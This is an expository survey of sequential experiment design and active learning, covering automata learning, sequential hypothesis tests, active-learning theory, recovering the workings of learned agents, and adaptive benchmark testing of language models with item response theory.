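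The investigator can also draw inputs at random and submit one only if two hypotheses that fit the data so far predict different answers for it. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) builds on a strategy of this kind by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the investigator examines about 1,535 random scores on average, but submits only about 14 of them when the cut-off is near the middle. This achieves most of the saving from bisection without designing any inputs, provided that examining an input takes negligible effort.

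### Angluin's method for systems with memory

Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, presented L*, a method for modelling finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states that accept or reject sequences of inputs. L* uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the investigator submits a sequence and sees whether the system accepts it. In an equivalence query, the investigator proposes a complete model and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the model and the system disagree.

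Suppose a device has buttons A and B and a lamp. The lamp is on after two presses of A, or five, or eight, and so on, and B has no effect. The investigator doesn't know these rules but can reset the device before each sequence of presses.

1. The investigator resets the device, then tries A and B separately. The lamp is off every time, so the simplest model has one state, in which the lamp is always off.
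2. The investigator proposes this model and receives the counterexample AA, which turns the lamp on.
3. The model treats the device after one press of A as if nobody had pressed anything. But one more press of A turns the lamp on in the first case and leaves it off in the second. These must be different states, and "press A once more" is a test that separates them.
4. The investigator applies this test after every sequence tried so far and after each sequence with one more press. Two presses of A turn out to lead to a third state. A further press of A leads to a state that matches the starting state, and B never changes the state.
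5. The investigator proposes the resulting model with three states, which is correct.

The whole process takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the same loop in general terms. The investigator treats two sequences as leading to the same state until some continuation produces different answers. Each counterexample adds to the sequences or continuations that the investigator compares.

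Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that bisection can locate where the model first went wrong in a long counterexample. The investigator replaces the first half of the counterexample with a short sequence that is equivalent in the model, and checks whether the answer changes. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) explains that the number of membership queries needed grows only with the logarithm of the counterexample's length.

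Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) state that, for a machine with m states, k possible inputs and counterexamples of at most n steps, L* needs at most m equivalence queries and (m + mk)m + m log n membership queries. For the combination lock with 21 states and two buttons, the limit is about 1,400 membership queries, although finding the combination can take more than a million presses.

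The difference comes from the equivalence query. L*'s first hypothesis is that the lock always stays closed, so any counterexample must contain the combination, which would otherwise have taken a million presses to find. To answer an equivalence query, someone must be able to compare the model with the system on every possible sequence, which is seldom possible for an opaque system. Without equivalence queries, no method can identify every finite automaton with a number of membership queries polynomial in the number of states.

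In practice, the investigator replaces the equivalence query with a set of tests, accepting the model if it agrees with the system on all of them and treating any disagreement as a counterexample. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) makes the same point as Moore, that no finite set of tests can exclude every other machine, so testers assume a limit on how many states the model is missing. According to *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), standard test sets that guarantee a correct model when up to k states are missing grow in proportion to the number of inputs raised to the power k. For a lock with two buttons and a model missing 20 states, that factor is 2^20, or about a million. A count that assumes an equivalence query is available leaves these tests out.

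Angluin suggested random tests as an easier substitute. The investigator draws sequences from a stated distribution and accepts the model if it predicts all the answers. Suppose the total risk of accepting a model with less than 99% fidelity must stay below 5%, however many models are proposed. The investigator can allow a 2.5% risk for the first proposal and halve it for each later one. The first proposal must then pass about 370 tests, and the tenth about 990. This limits the risk of accepting a model with low fidelity on that distribution, but the accepted model may not be exact. For example, a model predicting that a lock always stays closed would almost certainly pass.

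### Noisy answers: when to stop

If answers are noisy, the investigator uses Bayes' rule to update the hypotheses. This means multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observed answer if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The investigator must still decide what to ask next and when to stop.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test addresses the first. Suppose two hypotheses predict opposite verdicts on a form, and the system gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently on each submission. Each verdict then multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis that predicted it by nine. The investigator keeps submitting the form until the odds for either hypothesis reach a limit, such as 99 to 1. Here that happens once one verdict has come up three more times than the other, which gives odds of 729 to 1.

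A majority vote over five submissions is wrong 0.86% of the time. Wald's test is wrong 0.14% of the time and takes an average of 3.7 submissions, because it stops after three in the 73% of cases where those three agree. In about 7% of cases it needs seven or more, so an investigator with a strict limit on submissions per form can't rely on the average.

No test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The saving over a fixed sample is usually a constant factor. If one hypothesis predicts acceptance 55% of the time and the other 45%, a fixed sample needs about 540 answers for a 1% error rate, while Wald's test needs about 225 on average.

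*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives the general limit. The number of observations that a sequential test with error rate α needs is about log(1/α) divided by the divergence between the hypotheses, which is the average evidence one observation provides. Balsubramani compared this limit with the number of observations that sequential tests used on real data, including answers from a national science assessment. The tests used more than the limit, and the largest reason was usually that they reached a lower error rate than promised, while the limit assumes only the promised rate. In the example above, the investigator likewise asked for odds of 99 to 1 and got 729 to 1.

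### Noisy answers: what to ask next

Wald's test repeats the same kind of observation. Herman Chernoff extended it to an investigator who can choose among several experiments. At each step, the investigator finds the hypothesis that is currently most likely and chooses experiments that best distinguish it from every alternative. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2014), in *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop*, give an explicit version. If hypothesis i is the most likely, the investigator chooses each experiment u with a probability q(u) that maximises

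R = the minimum, over all rivals j, of Σ q(u) × D_u(i, j)

where D_u(i, j) is the average evidence that experiment u provides for i over j if i is true. The minimum means that the investigator concentrates on the rival that is hardest to exclude. For a small error probability P, the average number of experiments is about ln(1/P)/R.

Nitinawarat and Veeravalli apply this to a target that may be in one of M places or missing. A sequential searcher can spend most of the observations on the place that looks most likely, whereas a fixed design has to divide them among all M. The error probability therefore falls at M times the exponential rate under sequential search. Sequential search has no such advantage in showing that the target is missing, because the searcher has to check every place.

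Chernoff's guarantee is asymptotic. As the penalty for a wrong conclusion grows without limit, the ratio of his procedure's expected loss to the lowest possible expected loss approaches one. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, object that this ignores the number of hypotheses. Suppose one of 20 features determines the verdict, each query tests one feature, and 10% of verdicts are wrong. For an error probability of one in 1,000, Chernoff's formula gives about four queries, because it leaves out the queries needed to find the right hypothesis in the first place. But identifying one of 20 features takes about 4.3 bits, and each verdict provides at most 0.53 bits, so the investigator needs more than eight queries.

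Naghshvar and Javidi therefore add an earlier phase in which the investigator chooses experiments that distinguish all the hypotheses from one another. Chernoff's rule takes over once one hypothesis is likely enough. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2018), in *Sequential Experiment Design for Hypothesis Verification*, call these phases exploration and verification. They point out that in the verification phase the earlier methods draw experiments from a fixed random mixture, so the answers affect only the decision to stop or return to exploration. They proposed a more adaptive method for verification, which did better in some of their simulations, but they had not proved it optimal.

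All these procedures require the investigator to know how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli's search method requires knowing only the distribution of observations where there is no target. It locates a target with the same asymptotic efficiency as if the searcher also knew the distribution where there is one.

### When are the savings exponential?

In machine learning, using earlier labels to choose which inputs to label next is called active learning, and the number of labels needed is the label complexity. Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2005 that the exponential savings from bisection don't extend to active learning in general. Even without noise, active learning is essentially no better than passive learning in the worst case for most of the hypothesis classes that interest theorists.

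For example, a rule might accept only scores between two limits. The investigator has to find an accepted score before using bisection to locate the limits. If the accepted interval covers only 1% of the scale, each rejection rules out only a small part of the scale, so finding an accepted score takes on the order of 100 tests, about as many as passive sampling. If the interval is known to cover at least a tenth of the scale, nine evenly spaced tests are sure to hit it, and another 14 tests by bisection locate both limits to within a thousandth of the scale.

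Hanneke and Yang measure this difficulty with the star number. Suppose the class contains a rule and, for each input in some set, a rival that disagrees with the rule on that input and no other in the set. If the rule is true, the investigator has to test every input in the set to exclude all the rivals. The star number is the size of the largest such set.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Star number |
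|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | 1 | 2 |
| Parity rules on 20 features | 20 | 20 |
| Intervals covering at least a tenth of the scale | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| Intervals of any width | 2 | Infinite |
| Straight-line boundaries on a plane | 3 | Infinite |
| Conjunctions on 20 features | 20 | At least 1,048,575 |

Hanneke and Yang calculate the star numbers for cut-offs, intervals and straight lines, and the other two follow from their definition. They prove that without noise, and ignoring constants, an active learner needs at least as many labels as the smaller of the star number and 1/ε, and at most the star number times log(1/ε). Exponential savings for every distribution and every rule in the class therefore require a finite star number, and a useful saving requires a small one. The VC dimension determines how much data passive learning needs, but it can't be used to predict whether active learning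 will help, because parity rules and conjunctions have the same VC dimension and very different star numbers.

These are worst cases, and an investigator may need fewer tests on a particular distribution of inputs. For example, researchers have found large savings for straight-line boundaries when the inputs are spread evenly enough. Having an accepted form also allows large savings for conjunctions, because it excludes the rules that would take a million queries to find.

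Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proves a more optimistic result. For any class with a finite VC dimension and no noise, an investigator can convert any passive method into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial rule and distribution. This is compatible with Dasgupta's result because the saving may begin later for some rules than for others, and the investigator may not know when it has begun. If a system accepts nobody, an investigator can guess this correctly at once, but needs many more tests to be confident that there isn't a narrow accepted interval. *Activized Learning* cites a proof that methods that detect when they have reached a given accuracy sometimes can't outperform passive learning.

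Exponential savings are still possible with some noise. If each answer is wrong with probability at most β, Hanneke and Yang's bounds grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)². The factor is about 1.6 when β is 10% and 25 when β is 40%.

The exponential savings disappear if the hypothesis class lacks the true rule. The number of labels then grows as 1/ε² for both active and passive learning, once ε is small compared with the error of the best rule. Hanneke (2025) proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that active learning still helps for every class. It multiplies the main term in the number of labels by a factor proportional to the best rule's error. If that rule is wrong on 10% of inputs, active learning might need about a tenth as many labels, ignoring constants. This factor stays the same as the investigator demands more accuracy, so the saving isn't exponential.

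It can be hard to tell beforehand which of these situations applies to a particular class and distribution. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, give an algorithm that adapts to either. If any method can get close to the best rule's error with m queries, theirs reaches a similar error with about m log|H| queries. For the 3.5 billion conjunctions, log2|H| is about 32, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful when the possible saving is small. Price and Zhou also prove that improving on this factor in general is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it.

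## How does a cycle of hypotheses and experiments recover the workings of a learned agent?

Most procedures for choosing tests in sequence start from a list of hypotheses that contains the right one. Nobody can write such a list for an agent (a system that acts repeatedly and responds to the results) whose workings are unknown, so the investigator has to produce hypotheses along the way. One can do this with a committee of models, by repeatedly fitting several rival models, running the experiment on which their predictions differ most, and fitting them again. Each refit discards some hypotheses and brings in new ones.

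Researchers have used this cycle to recover simple learning programs, to describe what robots and language-model agents can do, and to find the equations behind simulated natural processes. In the best results, it needed between a fifth and a twenty-fifth as much data as less directed exploration. It helped much less with agents that behave erratically.

John Platt described the cycle in a 1964 essay in *Science* and called it strong inference. He argued that some sciences advance faster than others because their researchers habitually list alternative explanations and look for an experiment that would rule out at least one. In 2004, Ross King and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a robot that ran the cycle by itself, growing mutant strains of yeast on different nutrients to work out what certain genes do. Selecting experiments for what they would reveal cost about a third as much as always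 running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

### Two programs that learn from rewards

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) applied the cycle to two small programs that learn from rewards. Its theory learner has access only to the programs' choices.

Each program performs a two-armed bandit task, in which it picks one of two options on every trial and receives a reward of 1 or 0. An experiment is a schedule, fixed before the session starts, of the reward each option would give on each trial. The system can use earlier results to choose the next schedule.

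One of the programs uses Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated value for each option. After each choice, the program moves the chosen option's value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. A value of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward and falls to 0.45 without one. The program is more likely to pick the option with the higher value. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, it does so about 73% of the time.

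The other program is a leaky actor-critic. Its critic keeps a running average of recent rewards, and its actor stores a preference for each option. The preference for the chosen option grows if the reward exceeds the critic's average and shrinks if the reward falls below it. All preferences also fade by 5% on each trial.

Both programs have hidden state and make partly random choices, but each consists of only a few equations, so they are far simpler than a trained neural network.

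### Sparse networks as hypotheses

The ATLAS theory learner uses small recurrent neural networks as its hypotheses. A recurrent network carries some numbers over from one trial to the next, so it can represent memory. In an ordinary recurrent network, every number can influence every other, which makes the result hard to interpret. Éltető and colleagues used disentangled recurrent networks, which add an adjustable amount of noise to each connection. Training penalises the flow of information through the network, so noise blocks any connection that doesn't improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The remaining connections form a diagram of which quantities affect which.

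The size of the penalty determines how simple the hypothesis is. In each cycle, the system fits networks with 32 penalty sizes, each from four random starting points, giving 128 candidates. Networks with a high penalty may be too simple to fit the data, and those with a low penalty may fit chance patterns in the sample. To detect both problems, the system also trains networks on the odd-numbered experiments and tests them on the even-numbered ones, and vice versa.

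It then draws two candidates at random to serve as rivals, giving each the weight

w = 1 + exp((L − 0.5) / 0.01)

where L measures how well the candidate predicts choices it wasn't trained on, and 0.5 is chance. A candidate at chance has a weight of 2, one that scores 0.55 has a weight of about 149, and one that scores 0.60 has a weight of about 22,000. Early on, when every candidate is close to chance, the draw is nearly even and the system explores many kinds of hypothesis. Later, it nearly always compares good ones.

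### Finding the schedule that divides them

To score a possible schedule, the system has each network play through it many times and records the choices. It then calculates how probable each network's choices are according to that network and according to its rival. If ℓ_ij is the average log-probability that network j gives to the choices of network i, the score for K networks is

disagreement = the average of (ℓ_ii − ℓ_ij) over all pairs of different networks i and j

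The table gives the score for a single trial, using natural logarithms.

| Network A's chance of choosing left | Network B's chance of choosing left | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.76 |

Éltető and colleagues use the disagreement score to approximate expected information gain. Both quantities are zero when both networks predict a coin toss, but they can differ in size, because finding out which of two hypotheses is true gives at most one bit (0.69 nats), while the disagreement score has no upper limit.

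A session of 100 trials has 200 entries in its schedule, so there are 2^200 possible schedules, far too many to score. The system starts from a random schedule and goes through the entries in random order, switching each one between reward and no reward and keeping the change if the score rises. It stops when a full pass doesn't raise the score. The search can stop at a schedule that no single switch improves but that isn't the best overall, so the system repeats it from 128 random starts and keeps the best result.

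Éltető and colleagues first tried this search on pairs of Q-learners that differed only in how fast they learned. To distinguish a program that moves 20% of the way towards each reward from one that moves 5%, the search produced a schedule of five blocks. At first only one option gives rewards, then both do, then only the other, then both again, and finally only the first. The blocks change when the two programs have begun to behave alike, which happens as their learned values converge. Starting from zero, ten rewards in a row bring the faster program's value to 0.89 and the slower one's to 0.40. After 60 rewards the values are 1.00 and 0.95, and further rewards would do almost nothing to help distinguish the programs.

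The schedule also withheld a single reward in the middle of a block. This appears to be deliberate rather than a mistake, because the same omission occurred in all ten repetitions and the search would have reversed it if doing so had raised the score. When the comparison program learned faster, the search produced similar schedules with shorter blocks.

### How well the cycle recovered the programs

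The main test began with two random experiments. In each of 100 cycles, the system designed one schedule, ran it once on the program, and trained a set of networks from scratch on all the data. Éltető and colleagues ran the test eight times for each program.

They compared the resulting data with data from two kinds of schedule that ignore earlier results. In the random schedules, each option gave a reward on half the trials, independently of everything else. In the "expert-designed" schedules, each option's chance of reward drifted gradually up and down, as is common in psychology and neuroscience. To judge a set of data, they fitted 64 new networks to it, trained each for longer, and scored the best network in three ways.

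Behavioural similarity is the probability that the network assigns to the program's choices in 1,296 new sessions. After 100 experiments, the ATLAS theory learner's data scored nearly as high as data from 1,000 random experiments. The new sessions used drifting rewards, as the expert-designed schedules did, so this measure should, if anything, favour those schedules.

A network passes the structural similarity test only if its open connections form the same diagram as the program's equations, so a single extra connection makes it fail. For Q-learning, the previous choice and the previous reward must each affect two stored values, which affect the next choice but not each other. For the actor-critic, the critic must depend only on rewards and must influence the actor.

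| Program | ATLAS theory learner | Random schedules | Expert-designed schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100 experiments | 1,000 experiments | 1,000 experiments |
| Leaky actor-critic | 100 experiments | 1,000 experiments | Never reached |

The figures are the number of experiments each method took to match the ATLAS theory learner, which found the correct diagram in all eight runs. With only eight runs, its true success rate could be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence.

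Dynamical similarity compares how the hidden state changes in the program and the model. Éltető and colleagues trained additional networks to translate the program's internal values into the model's and back, then checked whether the two continued to match when given the same inputs. On Q-learning, 100 designed experiments did as well as 500 random ones, which is the low end of the five- to tenfold saving they report.

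The last two measures require access to the program's internal structure or values, which Éltető and colleagues had because they wrote the program. An investigator studying an opaque system could use only the behavioural measure.

### Where the saving comes from

Comparison with the expert-designed schedules is a better measure of the benefit of adaptivity than comparison with the random ones. The ATLAS theory learner clearly beat the expert-designed schedules on the actor-critic, but for Q-learning it was only competitive on some measures. Éltető and colleagues attribute its advantage to tailoring the experiments to each program. They could test this more directly by running the schedules tailored to one program on the other.

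The sparse networks seem to matter more for interpreting the result than for choosing the experiments. When Éltető and colleagues let ordinary recurrent networks choose the schedules, and fitted sparse networks only at the end, the schedules had much less visible structure. The data were significantly worse for predicting behaviour, but not for recovering the diagram or the hidden state. With eight runs of each version, they could have missed a moderate difference. The results also did not differ significantly overall when they drew the two rivals evenly from all candidates or always took the best.

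Counting only experiments leaves out the computing. Each cycle took 30 to 60 minutes, so a run lasted two to four days, and eight parallel runs occupied about a thousand processors or similar computing units. Training 128 candidates for 10,000 steps in each of 100 cycles takes 128 million training steps, while the final fit, which random data also need, takes 6.4 million. For a simulated program that can play another 900 sessions with little computing, random schedules are probably more efficient. With human volunteers or laboratory animals, the applications Éltető and colleagues have in mind, avoiding 900 sessions would matter far more than the computing.

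The test was also favourable because the cycle searched a class of models that contained a correct one. The actor-critic and the Q-learner each need only a couple of internal variables, and earlier work had shown that disentangled networks can represent both. Éltető and colleagues cite other studies in which random experiments did better because no available model was right.

### Describing what a robot can do

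Many AI systems carry out instructions, and their users need to know when an instruction will work and what else it may do. Researchers at Arizona State University have built programs that find this out by setting tasks for the system. The resulting model, written in a standard planning language, lists each instruction's preconditions (the facts that must hold beforehand) and its effects.

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a robot that serves in a café. It can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. The attempt succeeds 70% of the time, drains the battery 20% of the time, and changes nothing the other 10%.

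Suppose the investigator doesn't know any of this. The robot has three instructions (pick up, put down and move), and five kinds of fact describe its situation. Each kind of fact could appear in the preconditions and in the effects of each instruction, which makes 30 places. Each place can contain the fact, its opposite, or nothing, so there are 3^30 possible models, or about 206 trillion, even without the probabilities. The full number is larger because some facts can refer to more than one object or location.

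The program settles one place at a time. To find out whether picking up an item requires charge, it writes three models that differ only in that place. It then searches for a sequence of instructions that leads to a situation where two of the models predict different results, such as asking the robot to pick something up when its battery is flat. The robot's behaviour eliminates at least one of the two, so two informative answers settle the place, and 60 settle all 30. Verma explains in *Data Efficient Algorithms and Interpretability Requirements for Personalized Assessment* that so few are enough because rejecting one possible entry also rejects every complete model that contains it. The program never has to examine those models separately.

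This works because the language allows only conjunctions as preconditions. The program also needs a situation in which the instruction succeeds, just as the investigator of the screening system needed an accepted form. If the robot can't complete the sequence, its failure doesn't show which model is wrong, and the program has to find another starting point, in the worst case by searching at random.

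### Query counts for planning agents

An earlier version of the method handled only systems whose instructions always have the same effect. Each query gave the system a starting situation and a plan, and the system reported how many steps it could complete and where it ended up. The program found the correct model after an average of 201 queries in Sokoban and 252 in Doors, both simulated environments.

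Verma compared it with FAMA, a program that learns from recordings of a system's behaviour. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy then kept rising and falling, so a user wouldn't have known when to stop. In the Termes domain, where some instructions require a fact to be false, FAMA never found the correct model.

The 2023 version allows random effects. It first identifies the possible outcomes and then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs. Each query runs five times, which is too few to reveal an outcome with a 10% chance 59% of the time, so the program pools its observations across queries. Verma and colleagues compared it with GLIB, which explores by setting the system distant goals. On four simulated agents, including one that controls lifts and one that gives first aid, their program needed at most 4% as many samples as the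 more accurate version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which GLIB stopped improving. GLIB learned slightly faster on a warehouse robot with only two instructions, one of which always had the same effect.

These figures depend on conditions that an investigator may not have. Someone must supply the list of instructions, the vocabulary of facts and a program to recognise each fact. The agent must also work in a fully observable environment, preferably a simulator, since some queries would be dangerous to run on a real robot.

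When a system changes, the old model can also reduce the number of queries needed to model it again. Verma's *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* describes a version that starts from the old model and a few recordings of the updated system, uses them to guess which entries have changed, and tests those entries. It always reached high accuracy with fewer queries than starting from nothing, although the number grew with the size of the change.

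### Agents run by language models

An agent that follows general requests has no fixed list of instructions, so the investigator first has to discover what it can do. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) derives a list of capabilities from recordings of the agent's behaviour. It proves that, under certain conditions, random recordings will eventually reveal every capability the user's vocabulary can express. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many recordings, so it doesn't establish how many are needed in practice.

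Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, extend the approach to agents that run on language models and other trained networks. Their program records which facts change in the simulator and treats each achievable change as a possible request, such as "get the blue key". It then tries to learn when the agent fulfils the request, how often, and with what side effects.

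The program keeps two models that bound everything consistent with the data. Suppose an agent obtained the key when starting in the north-west quarter of a grid and failed when starting in the south-west. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for those two quarters. The optimistic model extends each pattern to every situation where the data don't contradict it, so it allows both success and failure in the two untested quarters. The program lacks information wherever the two models differ.

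To design a test, the program looks for a series of requests that will probably bring the agent to a situation where the models differ. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, which simulates many possible series and explores the promising ones further. The agent then carries out the chosen series 25 times, and the program updates both models. It stops when 20 consecutive tests have revealed nothing new or when time runs out.

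Some of the resulting descriptions would surprise a user. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini, moving through a small grid with locked doors, got the blue key 80% of the time when it started in the far quarter but failed when it started near the key. On its way to another part of the grid, it unnecessarily picked up a key and opened a door. A robot arm controlled by a Llama model put a green block on a yellow one in only about 6% of attempts, and in 40% it picked up the whole tower. Its camera software often mistook one block for the other when they were close together.

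Bramblett and colleagues compared their tests with random series of requests, using the same method to build models from the data, so any difference is due to the choice of tests. They measured error as the average gap between the predicted and observed probabilities of each outcome. With chosen tests, the error was about 60% lower for the grid agent and for an agent trained to cook in a simulated kitchen. For a conventional planning program that stacks blocks, random testing did about as well at first but eventually needed 19 times as many requests to reach the same error.

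The robot arm's error was only about 20% lower. The arm behaves so erratically that the program can't reliably steer it into the situations it is meant to test. A simulation of lifts posed a similar problem, because the agent had little ability to reach informative states on purpose.

Bramblett and colleagues prove that once every possible outcome has occurred and the two models agree, both describe the agent correctly, provided the vocabulary is adequate. But the models can't fully agree until the agent has tried each request in every situation, because the method allows any combination of facts as a condition and the pessimistic model never generalises to an unseen situation. With 20 yes/no facts, there could be about a million situations, as there are for the screening system when the investigator assumes nothing about its rule.

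The researchers accepted the need for more tests because an earlier version of their program, which generalised across similar objects and places, made poor predictions. A general rule would have been wrong about the grid agent, which could pick up the key from some quarters and not from others, even when the quarters were connected in the same way.

### Language models that propose the hypotheses

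In the examples so far, a designer chose the form of the hypotheses, such as sparse networks or planning rules. If the true model has a different form, more experiments can't recover it. Several recent systems ask a language model for new hypotheses when the existing ones fail. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on simulated natural laws and processes, so the results don't show how well they would recover the workings of an AI system.

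Gandhi and colleagues introduced the BoxingGym benchmark in 2025. It contains simple simulated problems from fields such as psychology and ecology. A language model can tackle them by in-context learning, in which it reads the results so far, chooses the next experiment and predicts outcomes directly, without fitting an equation. The benchmark's own agent, Box's Apprentice, adds explicit statistical models. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gandhi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this addition.

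*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses a language model only to suggest new equations when the best current one predicts badly. Ordinary numerical software fits the equations, calculates how strongly the data support each, and selects the experiment for which their predictions differ most. In one set of problems, the agent must find the equation that relates the speed of a chemical reaction to seven conditions, including temperature and acidity. It has 25 experiments for each reaction, including three supplied at the start, compared with six for a model of blood glucose and ten for a simulated nerve cell.

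Murphy scores the agent on its predictions for new experiments, not on whether it finds the true equation, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. Three of his examples, each after 15 experiments, show how an agent can succeed at one and fail at the other. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass.

| True law | Law that the agent found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Speed levels off as the main ingredient increases | The same | Below 0.01 |
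| The same, with an inhibitor and an effect of temperature | The true law with unnecessary extra factors | 0.033 |
| Speed keeps rising as a power of the main ingredient | A law that levels off | 0.115 |

The agent recovered the exact form once. Its equation for the second reaction passed but was partly wrong. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system, fitted a product of powers to both harder reactions, with an error of 0.750 on the second and 0.018 on the third, where the true law is a power law.

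Yuh and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Their example is a drug that slows an enzyme, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on (the substrate) or by attaching elsewhere. With one plausible set of values, the two explanations predict reaction speeds of 4.8% and 4.5% of the maximum when the substrate is scarce, too close for a noisy measurement to separate. When the substrate is abundant, they predict 98% and 50%.

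The numerical part of their system weights each equation by how well it predicts the data on average over its plausible parameter values, so an equation flexible enough to fit almost any data gets less weight. The system then chooses the experiment with the highest sum of expected information about which equation is right and expected information about its parameters. After each result, the language model receives the weights and the pattern of remaining errors. If the errors from a straight-line equation suggest a curve, the model can propose a curved one.

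Yuh and colleagues compared this system with other methods on four sets of simulated problems, including BoxingGym and Murphy's chemical reactions. It had the lowest final prediction error and found the exact form of the law most often. All the methods used the same language model, Claude Opus 5.5, so the differences came from the rest of the system. Removing the numerical feedback made predictions worse, as did choosing experiments to learn only about the equations or only about the parameters. These comparisons suggest that, contrary to BoxingGym's earlier finding, fitted models do help when their results guide both the next experiment and the next proposal.

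A language model may also recognise a law from its training. Textbooks describe how enzymes respond to inhibitors, but not the rules that a particular network has learned. Murphy's agent receives a description of the problem, whereas Yuh and colleagues removed the descriptions and variable names from three of their four sets, one of which uses altered laws of physics, so their system had to rely more on the data.

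*BBQ-Bench*, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, comes closer to the problem of an opaque system. A language model has to identify a hidden function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, without numerical software to weigh the hypotheses. Recent models did better than the people who tried the same tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest.

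## How much does sequential testing save on narrower questions about AI systems?

The cycles of hypothesis and experiment in the previous section were meant to predict what an agent would do in many situations. People who evaluate AI systems often have a much narrower goal, such as estimating a benchmark score, finding a single violation of a rule, or picking the better of two versions. Sequential tests can sometimes achieve these goals with a hundredth of the data or less, but most of that reduction comes from the narrower goal. Compared with a random or fixed set of queries that answers the same question, sequential tests usually reduce the data needed by a factor of six or less, and sometimes not at all.

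### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Several systems for shortening benchmarks use item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. The theory describes each test-taker by a single number, its ability θ (theta), and each question, or item, by a response curve. The curve gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

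The difficulty b sets the curve's position on the ability scale. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises, and so how sharply the item separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. The constant c is the probability that a very weak test-taker gets the item right, for instance by guessing. If c is zero, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

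Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about ability, and equals a²p(1 − p) when c is zero. The table gives the Fisher information for a language model with an ability of 1.

| Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |

The model will almost certainly get the easiest item right and the hardest one wrong, so an evaluator learns little from either answer. A small difference in ability changes the chance of success most when an item's difficulty equals the model's ability. An evaluator would need 14 of the easy items to learn as much as from one well-matched item with the same discrimination.

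The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 100 well-matched items with a discrimination of 2, or 45 with a discrimination of 3.

The evaluator doesn't know the model's ability at the start and so can't tell which items match it. Computerised adaptive testing therefore starts with an item of medium difficulty and re-estimates the ability after each answer. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

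### A benchmark score from 41 questions

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, an adaptive test unrelated to the ATLAS theory learner. After each answer, the test ranks the unused items by their information at the current ability estimate and picks one of the top five at random. It uses between 30 and 500 items, stopping within that range once the standard error of the ability estimate reaches a chosen limit.

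They tried the test on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense questions, after removing items that barely distinguished between models, which left 5,600. Abilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, and with a limit of 0.1 on the standard error of a model's estimated ability, the test used 41 items on average. The table compares its results with the models' scores on all 5,600.

| Items used | Number | Average error in ability | Average error in accuracy |
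|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 100 | 0.240 | 2.4 percentage points |
| tinyBenchmarks, a fixed selection | 97 | 0.198 | 1.9 percentage points |
| ATLAS adaptive test | 41 | 0.157 | 2.0 percentage points |

Using 41 items instead of 5,600 is a 137-fold reduction, but random selection can achieve most of it. If the error falls with the square root of the number of items, as sampling error does, about 140 random items would estimate accuracy as well as the 41 adaptive ones. Accepting an error of two percentage points therefore reduces the test about 40-fold, and choosing the items adaptively reduces it by a further factor of 3.5. By the same calculation, estimating ability as well would take about 230 random items, so adaptive selection reduces that number by a factor of nearly six.

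The adaptive test did worse on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Its accuracy estimates from 70 items were off by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for estimates from 100 random items. Even 70 random items would probably have given a better estimate than the adaptive test.

The calculated standard error can also understate the real error. A standard error of 0.1 should correspond to an average error of about 0.08. The actual average error was close to 0.08 on two of the five benchmarks but about twice as large on the other three, including HellaSwag. Raising the standard error limit to 0.3 shortened the HellaSwag test to the minimum of 30 items and increased the average error only to 0.165.

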